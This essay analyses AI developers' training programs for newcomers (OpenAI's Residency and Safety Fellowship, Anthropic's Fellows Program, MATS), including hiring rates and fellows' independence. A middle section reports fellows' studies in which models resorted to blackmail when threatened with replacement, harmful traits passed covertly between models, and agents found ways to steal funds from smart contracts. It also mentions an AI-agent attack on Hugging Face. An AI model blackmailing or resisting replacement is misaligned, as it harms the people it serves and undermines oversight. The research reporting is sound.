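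Lazarus described the residents as a bargain for OpenAI at a time when Meta was reportedly offering some established researchers more than $100 million to join. The comparison is somewhat unfair because residents were new to the field, but it suggests why a company might want to train its own researchers.

### How many residents stayed

The public statements about hiring refer to different groups of people and different steps.

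| Source | Group | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Fellows, first class of 2018 | OpenAI hired "a number" of the six |
| OpenAI | Fellows, second class of 2018 | OpenAI hired all six |
| Eastman, May 2024 | His own class of residents | About 50% "survival rate" |
| Hehir, August 2024 | Residents since 2022 | "Really high" conversion rate, but not 100% |
| Hehir, August 2024 | Residents who received an offer | All accepted |
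| Lazarus | Residents who performed well | Nearly all received an offer |

Eastman's 50% and Hehir's 100% are the easiest figures to reconcile. If OpenAI makes offers to five residents in a class of ten and all five accept, the acceptance rate is 100%, but the conversion rate (the share of all residents who stay) is 50%.

Eastman's class can also fit with a very high overall conversion rate, though this is less obvious. For example, if his class had eight people and four stayed, while 28 of the 32 people in other classes stayed, the overall rate would be 80%. These numbers are invented because neither speaker gave any, but Eastman did say that few residents started at any one time. In a class of six, two more offers would raise the rate from 50% to 83%.

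His class may also have been an early one. The Org's online profile, *Brydon Eastman*, lists him as joining OpenAI in January 2023, but also as working at his previous company until July of that year. Hehir, speaking after more than two years of the program, said OpenAI had learned a lot about whom to choose, so conversion could have improved by then.

"Really high" is also vague. Later in the talk where Eastman mentioned the 50%, one of the two speakers called the conversion rate quite high. People at OpenAI might use these words for a rate of 70%, especially for a program that takes a chance on newcomers. Hehir said the company didn't aim for 100%, because it knew it was taking some risks.

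Lazarus's statement resembles a line on OpenAI's residency page, where the company promised offers to residents "who perform well". If managers judge a resident's performance to be good when they want to hire that resident, such a statement will be true whatever the conversion rate is. Lazarus's article also quotes from Hehir's information session, so it is probably not independent confirmation that everyone accepted.

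The 100% acceptance rate is poor evidence that the Residency persuaded anybody to stay. OpenAI looked for people who were available to stay, and they had often left another career to come, so their acceptance is unsurprising. Anyone who disliked the work could also leave, or tell their manager, before OpenAI made an offer, and so would not be counted as refusing one.

Eastman thought residents who failed had usually tried too hard to perfect an idea before they had a first result. Some of them came from universities and got absorbed in the mathematics. Those who got offers tried things quickly and learned from what went wrong. If he is right, OpenAI was selecting for a way of working at the end of the program, in addition to whatever it had selected for at the start. That would not ensure that the people it chose agreed with the company's aims.

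The available evidence suggests that probably well over half of the residents from the first two years or so stayed at OpenAI, although about half of Eastman's class did not. That rate may not hold for 2026. In the 2024 and 2025 postings, OpenAI expected residents to develop into full-time contributors. For 2026, it wrote only that "some" might be considered for permanent jobs, depending on their performance and on business needs. OpenAI had already used business needs to decide when to open new places, according to a passage from its website in the forum thread *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*. Under the 2026 wording, business needs could also prevent a resident who had done well from staying. The new wording may be legal caution, and there is no public conversion figure since then to show whether residents' chances of staying have changed.

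### Coding the Residency for 2022 and 2026

The Residency is a useful worked example because OpenAI changed how people entered it but kept much else the same. The codes below use only what OpenAI published for each of the two years. Hehir's 2024 description is more detailed, but some of the features she mentioned may not have existed in 2022 or lasted until 2026.

| Dimension | 2022 | 2026 | Basis |
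|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Individual | One class with a common start; later, separate starts when teams have room |
| Formal or informal | Informal | Informal | Work inside research teams |
| Sequential or random | Unknown | Unknown | No stages named after arrival |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed | Fixed | Six months |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Mentoring by experienced staff |
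| Investiture or divestiture | Unknown | Unknown | No clear rule about residents' own research or previous work |

The "collective" code for 2022 was borderline. OpenAI promised no joint training and spread the residents across teams. But they all began on the same day, in the same office, for a program of the same length, so they would go through the early weeks and face the hiring decision together. By 2026, the posting did not guarantee that a resident would start with anyone else.

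The evidence for sequential entry varies by year. The Residency that Hehir described in 2024 was clearly sequential, with a starter project, a main project and two presentations. The 2022 and 2026 postings give a schedule for interviews but no stages for the six months that follow. Sequential entry is therefore "unknown" for those years, though the program may well have had stages in both.

The start date became flexible, but the program's length stayed fixed at six months. The code for serial entry in 2022 relies partly on OpenAI's announcement, which described the Residency as a new version of its mentorship programs. The evidence for 2026 is more direct, because OpenAI promised mentoring from experienced researchers.

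Investiture was the hardest dimension to code. The 2022 residents on the research track had to advance their team's agenda, so they had less freedom to propose projects than Google's residents did. They were also leaving their old fields, which looks like divestiture, but OpenAI wanted the skills they brought from those fields and didn't require them to accept that their earlier work was mistaken. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was looking for independent thinkers with unconventional backgrounds, which is too general to determine how to code this dimension.

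Only one of the six codes changed, from collective to individual entry. Jones would expect this to make residents a little more innovative. On Epstein's reading of Van Maanen and Schein, individual entry makes the outcome depend on the people around the newcomer, as informal entry already did. If so, matching residents to teams matters more than it did when they also belonged to a class.

The codes do not reflect that residents had a weaker prospect of a permanent job in 2026. By Van Maanen and Schein's reasoning about uncertain promotion, residents have more reason to please their managers if they know that only some of them may be considered for one. This could cancel out any independence they gain from entering alone.

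## Anthropic's Fellows Program, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's residents were employees who worked inside its research teams. In its first program for newcomers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid people to do safety research under its researchers' guidance without making them employees.

The program grew out of Anthropic's collaborations with people outside the company. Its researchers had completed about a dozen such projects in the year before the program began, and several employees had first worked with Anthropic this way. In December 2024 Anthropic announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. It was looking mainly for mid-career engineers and researchers who wanted to move into AI safety, though anyone could apply. Applications closed on 20 January 2025, and the first fellows were due to choose projects and mentors in March.

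Anthropic then changed the length of the fellowship twice. For the cohort due to start in October 2025, it offered about two months, with four more possible "based on how well the collaboration is going". By January 2026 it was offering four months, again with a possible extension, and recruiting for cohorts starting in May and July. In autumn 2026 Anthropic reported more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and was taking applications for January 2027.

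### Outside the company

Anthropic told applicants to the pilot that it would not officially employ them. In the summer 2025 posting, Anthropic said a "third-party talent partner" would employ fellows, who could get health insurance and a retirement plan through it. The 2026 postings offer a stipend and benefits that vary by country. They also include Anthropic's policies for full-time staff, with a note that these do not apply to fellows.

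The stipend was $2,100 a week in 2025 and rose to $3,850 for the 2026 cohorts. The new rate equals about $200,000 a year, close to the $210,000 OpenAI offered its residents in 2025. But fellows receive it for only four months, or just over $65,000 in total (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada before they start.

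Each fellow also has about $15,000 a month for computing, up from a pilot budget of about $10,000 that also covered other research costs. Over four months that is $60,000, nearly as much as the fellow's own pay. Pilot fellows could spend their budget only on publicly available models, either open models they could download or commercial ones they could use over the internet through a public API. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that fellows would "primarily" use outside infrastructure.

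Because of this restriction, fellows generally can't examine an unreleased model or look through the company's training records, as a resident on an OpenAI team might. But other researchers can repeat experiments that use public models, and Anthropic has less reason to keep the results secret. Anthropic does give some temporary researchers internal access. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* program, a separate four-month program for specialists in fields such as philosophy and law, provides the company's own evaluation tools.

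Fellows can work remotely or in shared spaces in Berkeley or London, where their mentors visit them. The Berkeley space belongs to Constellation, an organisation that also handles the program's applications and interviews. One of its teams supports both these fellows and OpenAI's fellowship. Anthropic told the pilot fellows that the shared spaces also hosted other AI safety researchers. A fellow in Berkeley may therefore spend most days among safety researchers who don't work for Anthropic.

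### From application to project

The summer 2025 posting gives the fullest public account of the selection process. Applicants named references, who first gave written feedback and later took calls. Applicants then took a 90-minute Python programming test and a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning. Those who passed discussed research ideas with a team lead for 15 minutes and spent five hours on a research project at home, which was followed by a half-hour review. The 2026 postings outline the same main parts more briefly.

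Most of this process tests whether applicants can carry out research quickly. Only the 15-minute conversation specifically tests whether they can come up with ideas, although the take-home project may have tested that too. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials. They don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. Earlier fellows came from fields including physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

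For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. From summer 2025 it looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Someone who wanted to do safety research at a university or for a government would have fit the first description better.

Once fellows are admitted, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to them, and the fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The ideas go through a selection before fellows hear them. In September 2025 Anthropic advertised for a program lead whose duties would include collecting proposals from its researchers, getting feedback on them and coordinating the choice of the best. The lead would also match fellows to projects based on their skills and interests. This suggests that staff make the match, but in the 2026 description fellows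 choose. The process may have changed in between, or fellows may state preferences that staff then try to meet.

Fellows in the pilot were to have weekly research meetings with Anthropic's researchers and exchange messages with them between meetings. The program leader's duties included organising talks, question-and-answer sessions and social events. The program aims for a public result, usually a paper. For the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to be the first author, or joint first author, of a paper.

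Anthropic does not guarantee fellows a job offer, but it tells applicants that doing well in the program may show that they would fit in at the company. The program leader was to help place successful fellows at Anthropic or at other safety organisations. In the same September 2025 advertisement, Anthropic wrote that most recent hires on its Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, had come through the fellowship or similar collaborations.

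### How many published and how many stayed

Anthropic has published several sets of figures on what happened to its fellows. They cover different groups, and some count job offers while others count people who joined. The December 2025 figures come from a Twitter post, which Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* paraphrased.

| Date | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% of the first cohort published | 40% of the first cohort joined |
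| January 2026 | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% in "previous cohorts" received an offer |
| June 2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% in "previous cohorts" received an offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% of fellows published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined |

The early percentages describe very few people. If the first cohort had 15 members, the most Anthropic had planned for, 40% was six people. One more or one fewer would have changed the rate by almost seven percentage points.

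In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic attributed the 80% to "previous cohorts", which made these results look broader than they were. By June it had changed this to "one of our earlier cohorts", which Rumage identified as the first. The cohort due to start in October 2025 would hardly have had time to finish by January if its members had received the four-month extension.

The fall from 80% to 65% for papers and from 40% to 35% for jobs may not reflect a real decline. The first paper figure counts fellows who produced a paper, even if it had only been submitted to a conference, while the autumn figure counts fellows who published work, which could include a software tool or a blog post. The autumn figure may also include fellows who were still working on their projects. It still means that at least 130 people had published something from their fellowship, which is a more impressive result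 than 80% of a dozen or so.

The change in the job figures could be due to wording, since some of the earlier figures count offers. If 42% of fellows received offers and 36% joined, that would fit both the January and the autumn statements without any change in Anthropic's hiring. The range of 25–50% probably means that the rate differed between cohorts, and it is consistent with an overall rate of 35–40%.

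The number of people who joined is harder to work out because Anthropic calculated this percentage from past cohorts only. At least 70 had joined if all 200 fellows had finished by then, or at least 53 if only 150 had. Either figure is large for a program that began with 10 to 15 places, although the rate is probably lower than OpenAI's residency had in its first years.

Anthropic also says it has supported "many more" fellows to work on safety full-time elsewhere. It gives no number, and "many more" could mean either a larger group than those who joined Anthropic or just a lot of other people. Some fellows who didn't join may have left safety research or returned to their studies.

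### From one track to five

The pilot covered only safety research. Its areas included scalable oversight (supervising models that are more capable than the people checking them), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), and AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that deserve consideration).

By January 2026 Anthropic was also advertising a separate security fellowship with its own mentors, among them Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher. It ran the security and safety fellowships in partnership and asked people to apply to only one. The first requirement in both postings was that applicants be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Some security projects, such as defending models against misuse, would also have fitted the safety program.

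Anthropic expanded the fellowship further in spring 2026. By April it had divided the program into "workstreams" and changed the stated purpose from AI safety research to fostering "AI research and engineering talent". The five tracks listed in June were safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By September the last of these had become the Anthropic Institute Fellows, with a focus on economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

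The reinforcement learning track is the clearest departure from safety. Its fellows might build environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model practises on during training. Some environments would be for safety-related tasks, and others would make Claude better at skills in the fellow's own field, such as chemistry or accounting. Improving those skills is product development, even if the fellow cares a great deal about safety. Fellows might also work on the quality of training data or on the learning algorithms.

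In its June posting, Anthropic distinguished safety and security projects from "capabilities-focused" ones. Constellation supported fellows on safety and security projects, while Anthropic supported the others directly. Anthropic was working on separate applications for the two kinds of project, but in the meantime it considered every candidate for all five tracks by default. It had also broadened the motivation it looked for in applicants, from reducing catastrophic risks to making sure that AI is safe and beneficial for society.

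"Safety fellowship" was an accurate name for the whole program until spring 2026. Since then, it has fit the safety track and most of the security track, while whether it fits the economics and policy track depends on the project. Anthropic still announced the January 2027 cohort as a program "for AI safety research", which is misleading if a fellow on the reinforcement learning track spends four months making Claude more capable.

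The published outcomes mostly predate this change, when the program was still almost entirely about safety and security. The first cohort recruited for all five tracks was due to run from 20 July 2026 to around 20 November, finishing after Anthropic had published its autumn figures. Future figures will be hard to compare with those unless Anthropic reports each track separately.

### Blackmail, owls and other projects

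In one of the best-known projects, fellows tested 16 leading models, including Claude, in simulated companies where the models could send emails on their own and access sensitive information. The fellows then created a conflict, for example by having the company plan to replace the model or by giving the model a goal that clashed with the company's. According to Anthropic, models from several developers responded harmfully, including with blackmail.

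Another project was about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers started with a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models were built from the same base model.

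Either result could embarrass Anthropic. One suggests that its product may blackmail users. The other, the owl experiment, raises doubts about the common industry practice of training new models on text written by older ones. Such text could still pass on a harmful tendency even if the developer checks it for harmful content and finds none.

Anthropic credits the subliminal learning study to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with mentors including Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who leads a separate research group. The credits list who did the work and who supervised it, but not whose idea it was. If the project followed the usual route, a mentor suggested the starting point and the fellows developed it.

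The blackmail study also did Anthropic less harm than one might expect. It found the problem in models from several developers, so Claude did not look uniquely bad. It supported Anthropic's longstanding public argument that advanced AI could be dangerous and needs more safety research. Publishing it took some willingness to look bad, but didn't require the company to question its own strategy.

Other fellows produced work Anthropic could use. One developed a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Given a handful of attacks, the method blocks the whole class they belong to, and it became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's more capable models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, working with two Anthropic mentors, released free software that partly traces the internal steps a model takes to produce an answer. In a security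 project, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that found ways to steal $4.6 million from smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and transfer money automatically.

A harder test of independence would be a project about Anthropic's conduct, such as whether the company has kept its safety commitments or released a model before testing it properly. None of the projects that Anthropic highlights to applicants is of this kind, which isn't surprising, since they are recruitment examples and the safety track is for technical research. But such a project would need an Anthropic researcher willing to mentor it, and probably internal records that fellows don't normally see.

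### Coding the 2026 program

The codes below are for the safety track as Anthropic described it in 2026.

| Dimension | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Cohorts with start dates, joint matching and shared workspaces |
| Formal or informal | Formal | Fellows work apart from Anthropic's staff |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Project selection and matching, then research, then a public result |
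| Fixed or variable | Fixed | Four months |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Mentors from Anthropic's research staff |
| Investiture or divestiture | Unknown | Fellows choose among mentors' ideas; no rule about their earlier work |

The formal code is the most open to dispute, because fellows have no classroom or curriculum and learn research by doing it, much as Google's and OpenAI's residents did. But the residents sat with regular staff, while fellows have a different status from staff, usually work in a different building and mostly use different tools. This separation makes their entry formal. Remote fellows are also separated from each other, so the collective code fits them less well.

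The October 2025 cohort's timing would be coded as variable. Fellows knew they had two months, but the other four depended on their progress and performance, judged by criteria the new program leader had yet to design. In Van Maanen and Schein's account, that uncertainty favours conformity. When Anthropic moved to four months for everyone, it removed a judgment that would have come halfway through many projects, but kept the possibility of an extension at the end.

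Investiture is "unknown" because Anthropic does not promise fellows that they can propose their own projects, as Google's residents could. Fellows choose from a list of other people's ideas, which gives them more say than OpenAI's 2022 residents, who had to advance their team's agenda. But that choice is not strong evidence that Anthropic values the interests a newcomer brings.

Jones would expect all five coded features to produce custodians. Van Maanen and Schein, as Epstein reads them, would agree about four of them but not about the fixed term. Epstein's caveat about solidarity among newcomers who learn apart from regular staff may also apply, especially because Anthropic's fellows share a workspace with researchers who have no obligations to the company.

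### Do the terms encourage fellows to conform?

Several features of the program could make fellows conform. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects, and its staff select the best ones. The fellows have said they would be interested in working at Anthropic, and the mentor who sees their work every week is an obvious person for the company to ask about hiring them. A fellow might avoid an awkward question, or soften the answer to one, unprompted.

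But fellows have more freedom than this suggests. They choose their projects and help shape them. They publish under their own names, and a good paper is useful to them at any employer. Most don't end up at Anthropic. They also work largely with public tools, which makes it easier for outsiders to check what they report.

Fellows' freedom to shape a project does little to address the concern about which questions get studied. A fellow can greatly improve a mentor's idea, change the experiment and even reverse the expected conclusion, but a topic that no mentor wants to supervise never reaches the list. This need not be censorship, since newcomers often don't know which problems are important or feasible, and a bad choice could waste the whole four months. PhD students often take their first project from a supervisor for the same reason. Still, more than 200 people have spent months on questions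 that one company's researchers found interesting.

Publication is a better answer to the worry about softened results. The blackmail and subliminal learning studies are evidence that fellows can report findings a cautious public relations department would rather keep quiet. But both are successes that Anthropic chose to highlight. Up to 35% of fellows have published nothing from their fellowship, which could have many innocent explanations, such as failed experiments or unfinished drafts. Anthropic hasn't said how many projects ended for each reason, and it doesn't state in its postings whether it can delay or block a paper.

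The hope of a job offer from Anthropic can affect all fellows, including the majority who later work elsewhere, because they don't know at the start whether they will get one. Their working elsewhere is therefore weaker evidence that they felt no pressure than it first appears. Those who move to another safety organisation will probably also want a recommendation from their mentor. Only fellows who already have a job to go to, or don't want one in the field, are free of this pressure, and they are less likely to be admitted because Anthropic says it prefers people interested in working there.

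I think the case that fellows conform is fairly strong for their choice of questions and weak for their findings. A fellow who accepts a mentor's question has not necessarily accepted the company's aims, and may have picked the project because the answer could cause trouble. The program also gives fellows a published body of work that outsiders can read, which OpenAI's residents lacked. Anyone who suspects that fellows go easy on Claude can compare the fellows' papers with those of researchers who tested the same public models without Anthropic's money.

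## OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and other programs running in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship, which resembles Anthropic's fellowship more than OpenAI's own Residency. It pays people outside the company to research AI safety from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) called it a pilot, meant to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent".

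OpenAI invited applications from researchers, engineers and practitioners in fields such as computer science, social science, cybersecurity and privacy. It valued research ability and technical judgment more than credentials, but it asked for references. Applicants had four weeks to apply, until 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. The priority topics included ethics, safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps.

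Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and regular mentoring from OpenAI staff. By the end, they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems). They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, where Anthropic's fellows also have space. OpenAI gives them credits for its public API but no access to its internal systems. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't promise fellows a permanent job or an interview for one.

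OpenAI does not appear to have named the first fellows or said how many there are. The nine posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 are about other topics, such as new models and protections for teenagers. The fellows' work isn't due until February, so for now the program's terms are the main evidence about it.

### What changes for someone outside

A fellow has less contact with OpenAI's staff than a resident. Residents spend six months inside a team and can pick up what their colleagues take for granted, including which worries they dismiss. A fellow may know only a mentor and a few other employees. OpenAI's fellows in Berkeley, like Anthropic's fellows, work mostly among people from other organisations. Constellation's Berkeley centre has more than 300 visitors a week. A remote fellow may have no colleagues nearby, which could make the mentor's opinion matter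 more.

Fellows also have fewer secrets to keep. Someone who has never seen an unreleased model can discuss their research with friends, or criticize OpenAI later, without first working out what is confidential. But, as at Anthropic, fellows see little of the company's internal work.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside safety organisations would become "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the actual terms fell well short. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four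 organisations, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The safety fellows see less than the assessors and probably have more freedom to publish, although OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it reviews their work first. They depend on the company for income, mentors and use of its models. Fellows typically have no authority over releases, and OpenAI gave no details of how it would use their findings, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. A fellow could still change how OpenAI tests its models by publishing a better test that the company adopts.

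### A safety program after the safety teams

OpenAI posted the announcement on social media a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow drew attention to the timing. He and Marantz reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes three teams that OpenAI dissolved. OpenAI set up the superalignment team in mid-2023 to study how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its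 leader Miles Brundage left, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

The objection is that OpenAI is paying outsiders to study safety instead of rebuilding its internal team. OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web's article appeared, so its closest reply is the program's stated purpose of supporting independent research and training new people. That purpose is reasonable, and OpenAI did not present the fellowship as a replacement for an internal team. The fellowship would be a poor replacement because fellows can't examine the systems that such a team would be responsible for.

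The timing is weak evidence of a cover-up. OpenAI had already arranged a workspace and a timetable running into the next year, which would be hard to do in a few hours, but it could have chosen the announcement day in response to the article.

OpenAI still has safety researchers. Its safety team offers projects through MATS, an independent training program, whose page for applicants, *OpenAI Safety Team*, lists 18 OpenAI employees as possible mentors. But Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities, and the list doesn't show how much computing power these employees have or whether management listens to them.

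### MATS and where its alumni go

No developer owns MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars). The program places newcomers with established safety researchers for 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London, and some stay for another 6 to 12 months.

MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week, or $15,000 for the 12 weeks, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). This is about a third of Anthropic's weekly rate, but MATS also provides meals and housing or a housing allowance. Each fellow gets another $2,000 a week for computing. MATS sponsors visas, which opens the program to people who couldn't take up Anthropic's fellowship.

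The summer 2026 MATS program was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki. Its partners included Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. MATS has now supported more than 630 researchers, who have contributed to over 215 papers. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research Program* gives an earlier count of 446 researchers.

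The available descriptions of what alumni do next are vague and don't include percentages. Longterm Wiki mentions jobs at leading safety organisations, and cleverhack writes that the program "frequently converts into lab roles", meaning jobs at AI developers. Constellation runs a comparable five-month fellowship called Astra. According to a forum post titled *astra fellowship apply by may 3rd*, 80% of its first cohort found full-time AI safety jobs. That figure doesn't separate AI developers from other employers, so it can't be compared with the conversion figures for Anthropic or OpenAI.

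Some MATS alumni have started organisations, including Apollo Research. Apollo is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it has staff who work partly inside OpenAI without being employees there.

### Does it matter who runs the program?

Independent management seems to make little difference to which questions fellows study. Most fellows in the OpenAI stream work closely with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' current research. One suggested project is an automatic reviewer that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for more permissions. Others use data from OpenAI's products to build tests, or turn safety research into tools for everyday use. These projects are at least as close to the company's own work as anything in the Safety Fellowship announcement.

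MATS tells applicants to this stream that a concrete overlap with a mentor's interests matters more than a broad interest in safety. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg, who has applied to several AI safety programs, argues that each project offered by MATS and three other independent programs is a kind of bet by a senior researcher on what will prove useful. Newcomers choose among these projects, much as Anthropic's fellows do.

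MATS fellows have less to lose by disappointing one company than Anthropic fellows do, because Anthropic provides its fellows' income, mentors and best-known route to a job. A MATS fellow who falls out with an OpenAI mentor still has a stipend from MATS and has spent the summer around people from many other organisations. The fellow may still need that mentor's recommendation, but can use it to apply to more places.

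A fellow who depends on one or two mentors might, if a mentor leaves, lose both the project's supervisor and the person most likely to recommend them to the company. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three people working on safety, including Tomek Korbak, one of the 18 employees on the OpenAI stream's list. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

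MATS would also be a good place to study how mentors affect newcomers' opinions. Fellows with OpenAI mentors and fellows with mentors at non-profits have the same stipend and basic program. If someone surveyed both groups about OpenAI on the first day and again after 12 weeks, different changes in their answers would suggest that the mentors or the projects had influenced them. Applicants choose their streams, so the groups would not be random samples, but the first survey would show how much their opinions differed at the start.

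### Two years to pursue one idea

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for the MATS Residency, a longer program for people who already have a substantial body of research. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays between $155,000 and $285,000 a year. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, in three intakes with flexible start dates, and the first residents are due to begin in early 2027.

Residents join one of three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, such as machine learning professors, and for MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". Incubation is for those starting a research agenda or an organisation. Anchor offers one to two years as a staff researcher with an independent agenda. Its progress checks include a 12-week review cycle and a review of the resident's independence after a year, according to MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*.

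The Residency largely avoids the problem of mentors choosing the research questions, because residents bring their own and keep ownership of their ideas. MATS also promises that they can take calculated risks without fear of unconventional outcomes. A resident could in principle spend two years studying whether developers keep their safety commitments, a subject missing from the projects Anthropic highlights to applicants.

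Developers still have some influence. The program's advisors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and MATS consults its advisors on applications "where appropriate". The wording of the Bridge track also suggests that MATS regards a job at a frontier developer as a normal next step, and that prospect might affect whom residents choose to criticize.

### New programs inside the companies

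OpenAI has also begun taking interns as a group. One of them described the process in The Next Web's *I was in OpenAI's first intern cohort*. The interviews mostly tested ordinary software engineering, such as algorithms and system design, and covered AI less than the intern had expected. The intern shipped code on the first day, without a long introduction.

This was about as informal as entry can be, and it was also disjunctive in Epstein's strict sense because the first cohort had no earlier one to copy. The intern recalled that nobody could tell applicants what the interviews would be like or what background OpenAI wanted.

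Anthropic has added a residency for established technical leaders, who do paid research at the company for six weeks to six months. Applications are open until 22 November 2026. Unlike Google's and OpenAI's residencies, the program is for people who already have a career in technology, so its graduates may have less need to please a manager.

### Coding the Safety Fellowship and MATS

MATS is not itself a developer, so its codes describe how participants stand in relation to the developers whose staff mentor or advise them.

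| Dimension | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS, 12-week program | MATS Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Collective | Individual |
| Formal or informal | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Sequential or random | Unknown | Sequential | Sequential |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed | Fixed | Unknown |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Serial |
| Investiture or divestiture | Unknown | Unknown | Investiture |

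The Safety Fellowship's cohort shares common dates, but OpenAI named no stages between the first day and the final output. The sequential code is based only on the optional extension for the 12-week program, and on the Anchor track's regular reviews for the Residency. MATS residents start at different times with individual plans, although those on the Anchor track have fortnightly check-ins with a peer. It is unclear whether the review after a year decides how long they stay, so the timetable is coded "unknown". The serial code for the Residency is also weak, because an outside advisor may do much less than a mentor.

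Jones would expect the four known features of the Safety Fellowship to produce custodians. It is harder to say what a MATS newcomer would be a custodian of. A fellow might accept a mentor's methods and research agenda without accepting any of the strategy of the mentor's employer, especially after a summer with people who work for that employer's critics.

### Bengio's call to leave

All these programs can lead to jobs at frontier developers. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in an open letter that people who care about safety should leave such jobs. He addressed the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and also appealed to them to help with safety research elsewhere.

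Bengio writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives talk about the danger but face pressure from shareholders and competitors. He rejects the argument that one company or country must build advanced AI first because the others would be worse, since in his view none of them is prepared to build it safely.

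He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and were only trying to make their own part of the work as safe as possible. In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, such people may be innovative about their methods but custodial about the aim. A fellowship that taught newcomers to do excellent safety research could easily produce more of them.

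Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting, which gives him an interest in the matter but doesn't make his argument wrong. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it and similar groups need people.

Joe Benton (2026) gives a similar reason for leaving in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. His next employer, METR, evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems from outside. Outside evaluators keep some of the access that Bengio concedes is valuable, but only as much as the companies allow. Critics made the same complaint about OpenAI's assessors.

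In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) makes the case for staying. He agrees that a long global pause in AI development would be the best outcome, but argues that if nobody can get one, the leading companies that take safety seriously could pause together for as long as they are ahead of less careful rivals, perhaps two months or six. They would spend the time on safety research, using AI systems close to the most dangerous level, and would need the best safety teams they could get. If the people who could do this work had already quit, the companies would waste the pause. Alexander thinks those people would have given up this backup plan for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

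Alexander and Bengio disagree mostly about whether management would use the lead in this way. Alexander thinks people must work to bring this about, whereas Bengio thinks leaders already know the risks and have not done enough. Someone considering a job through one of these programs would have to judge the particular company, and a fellow who has never been allowed inside has little evidence for that judgment.

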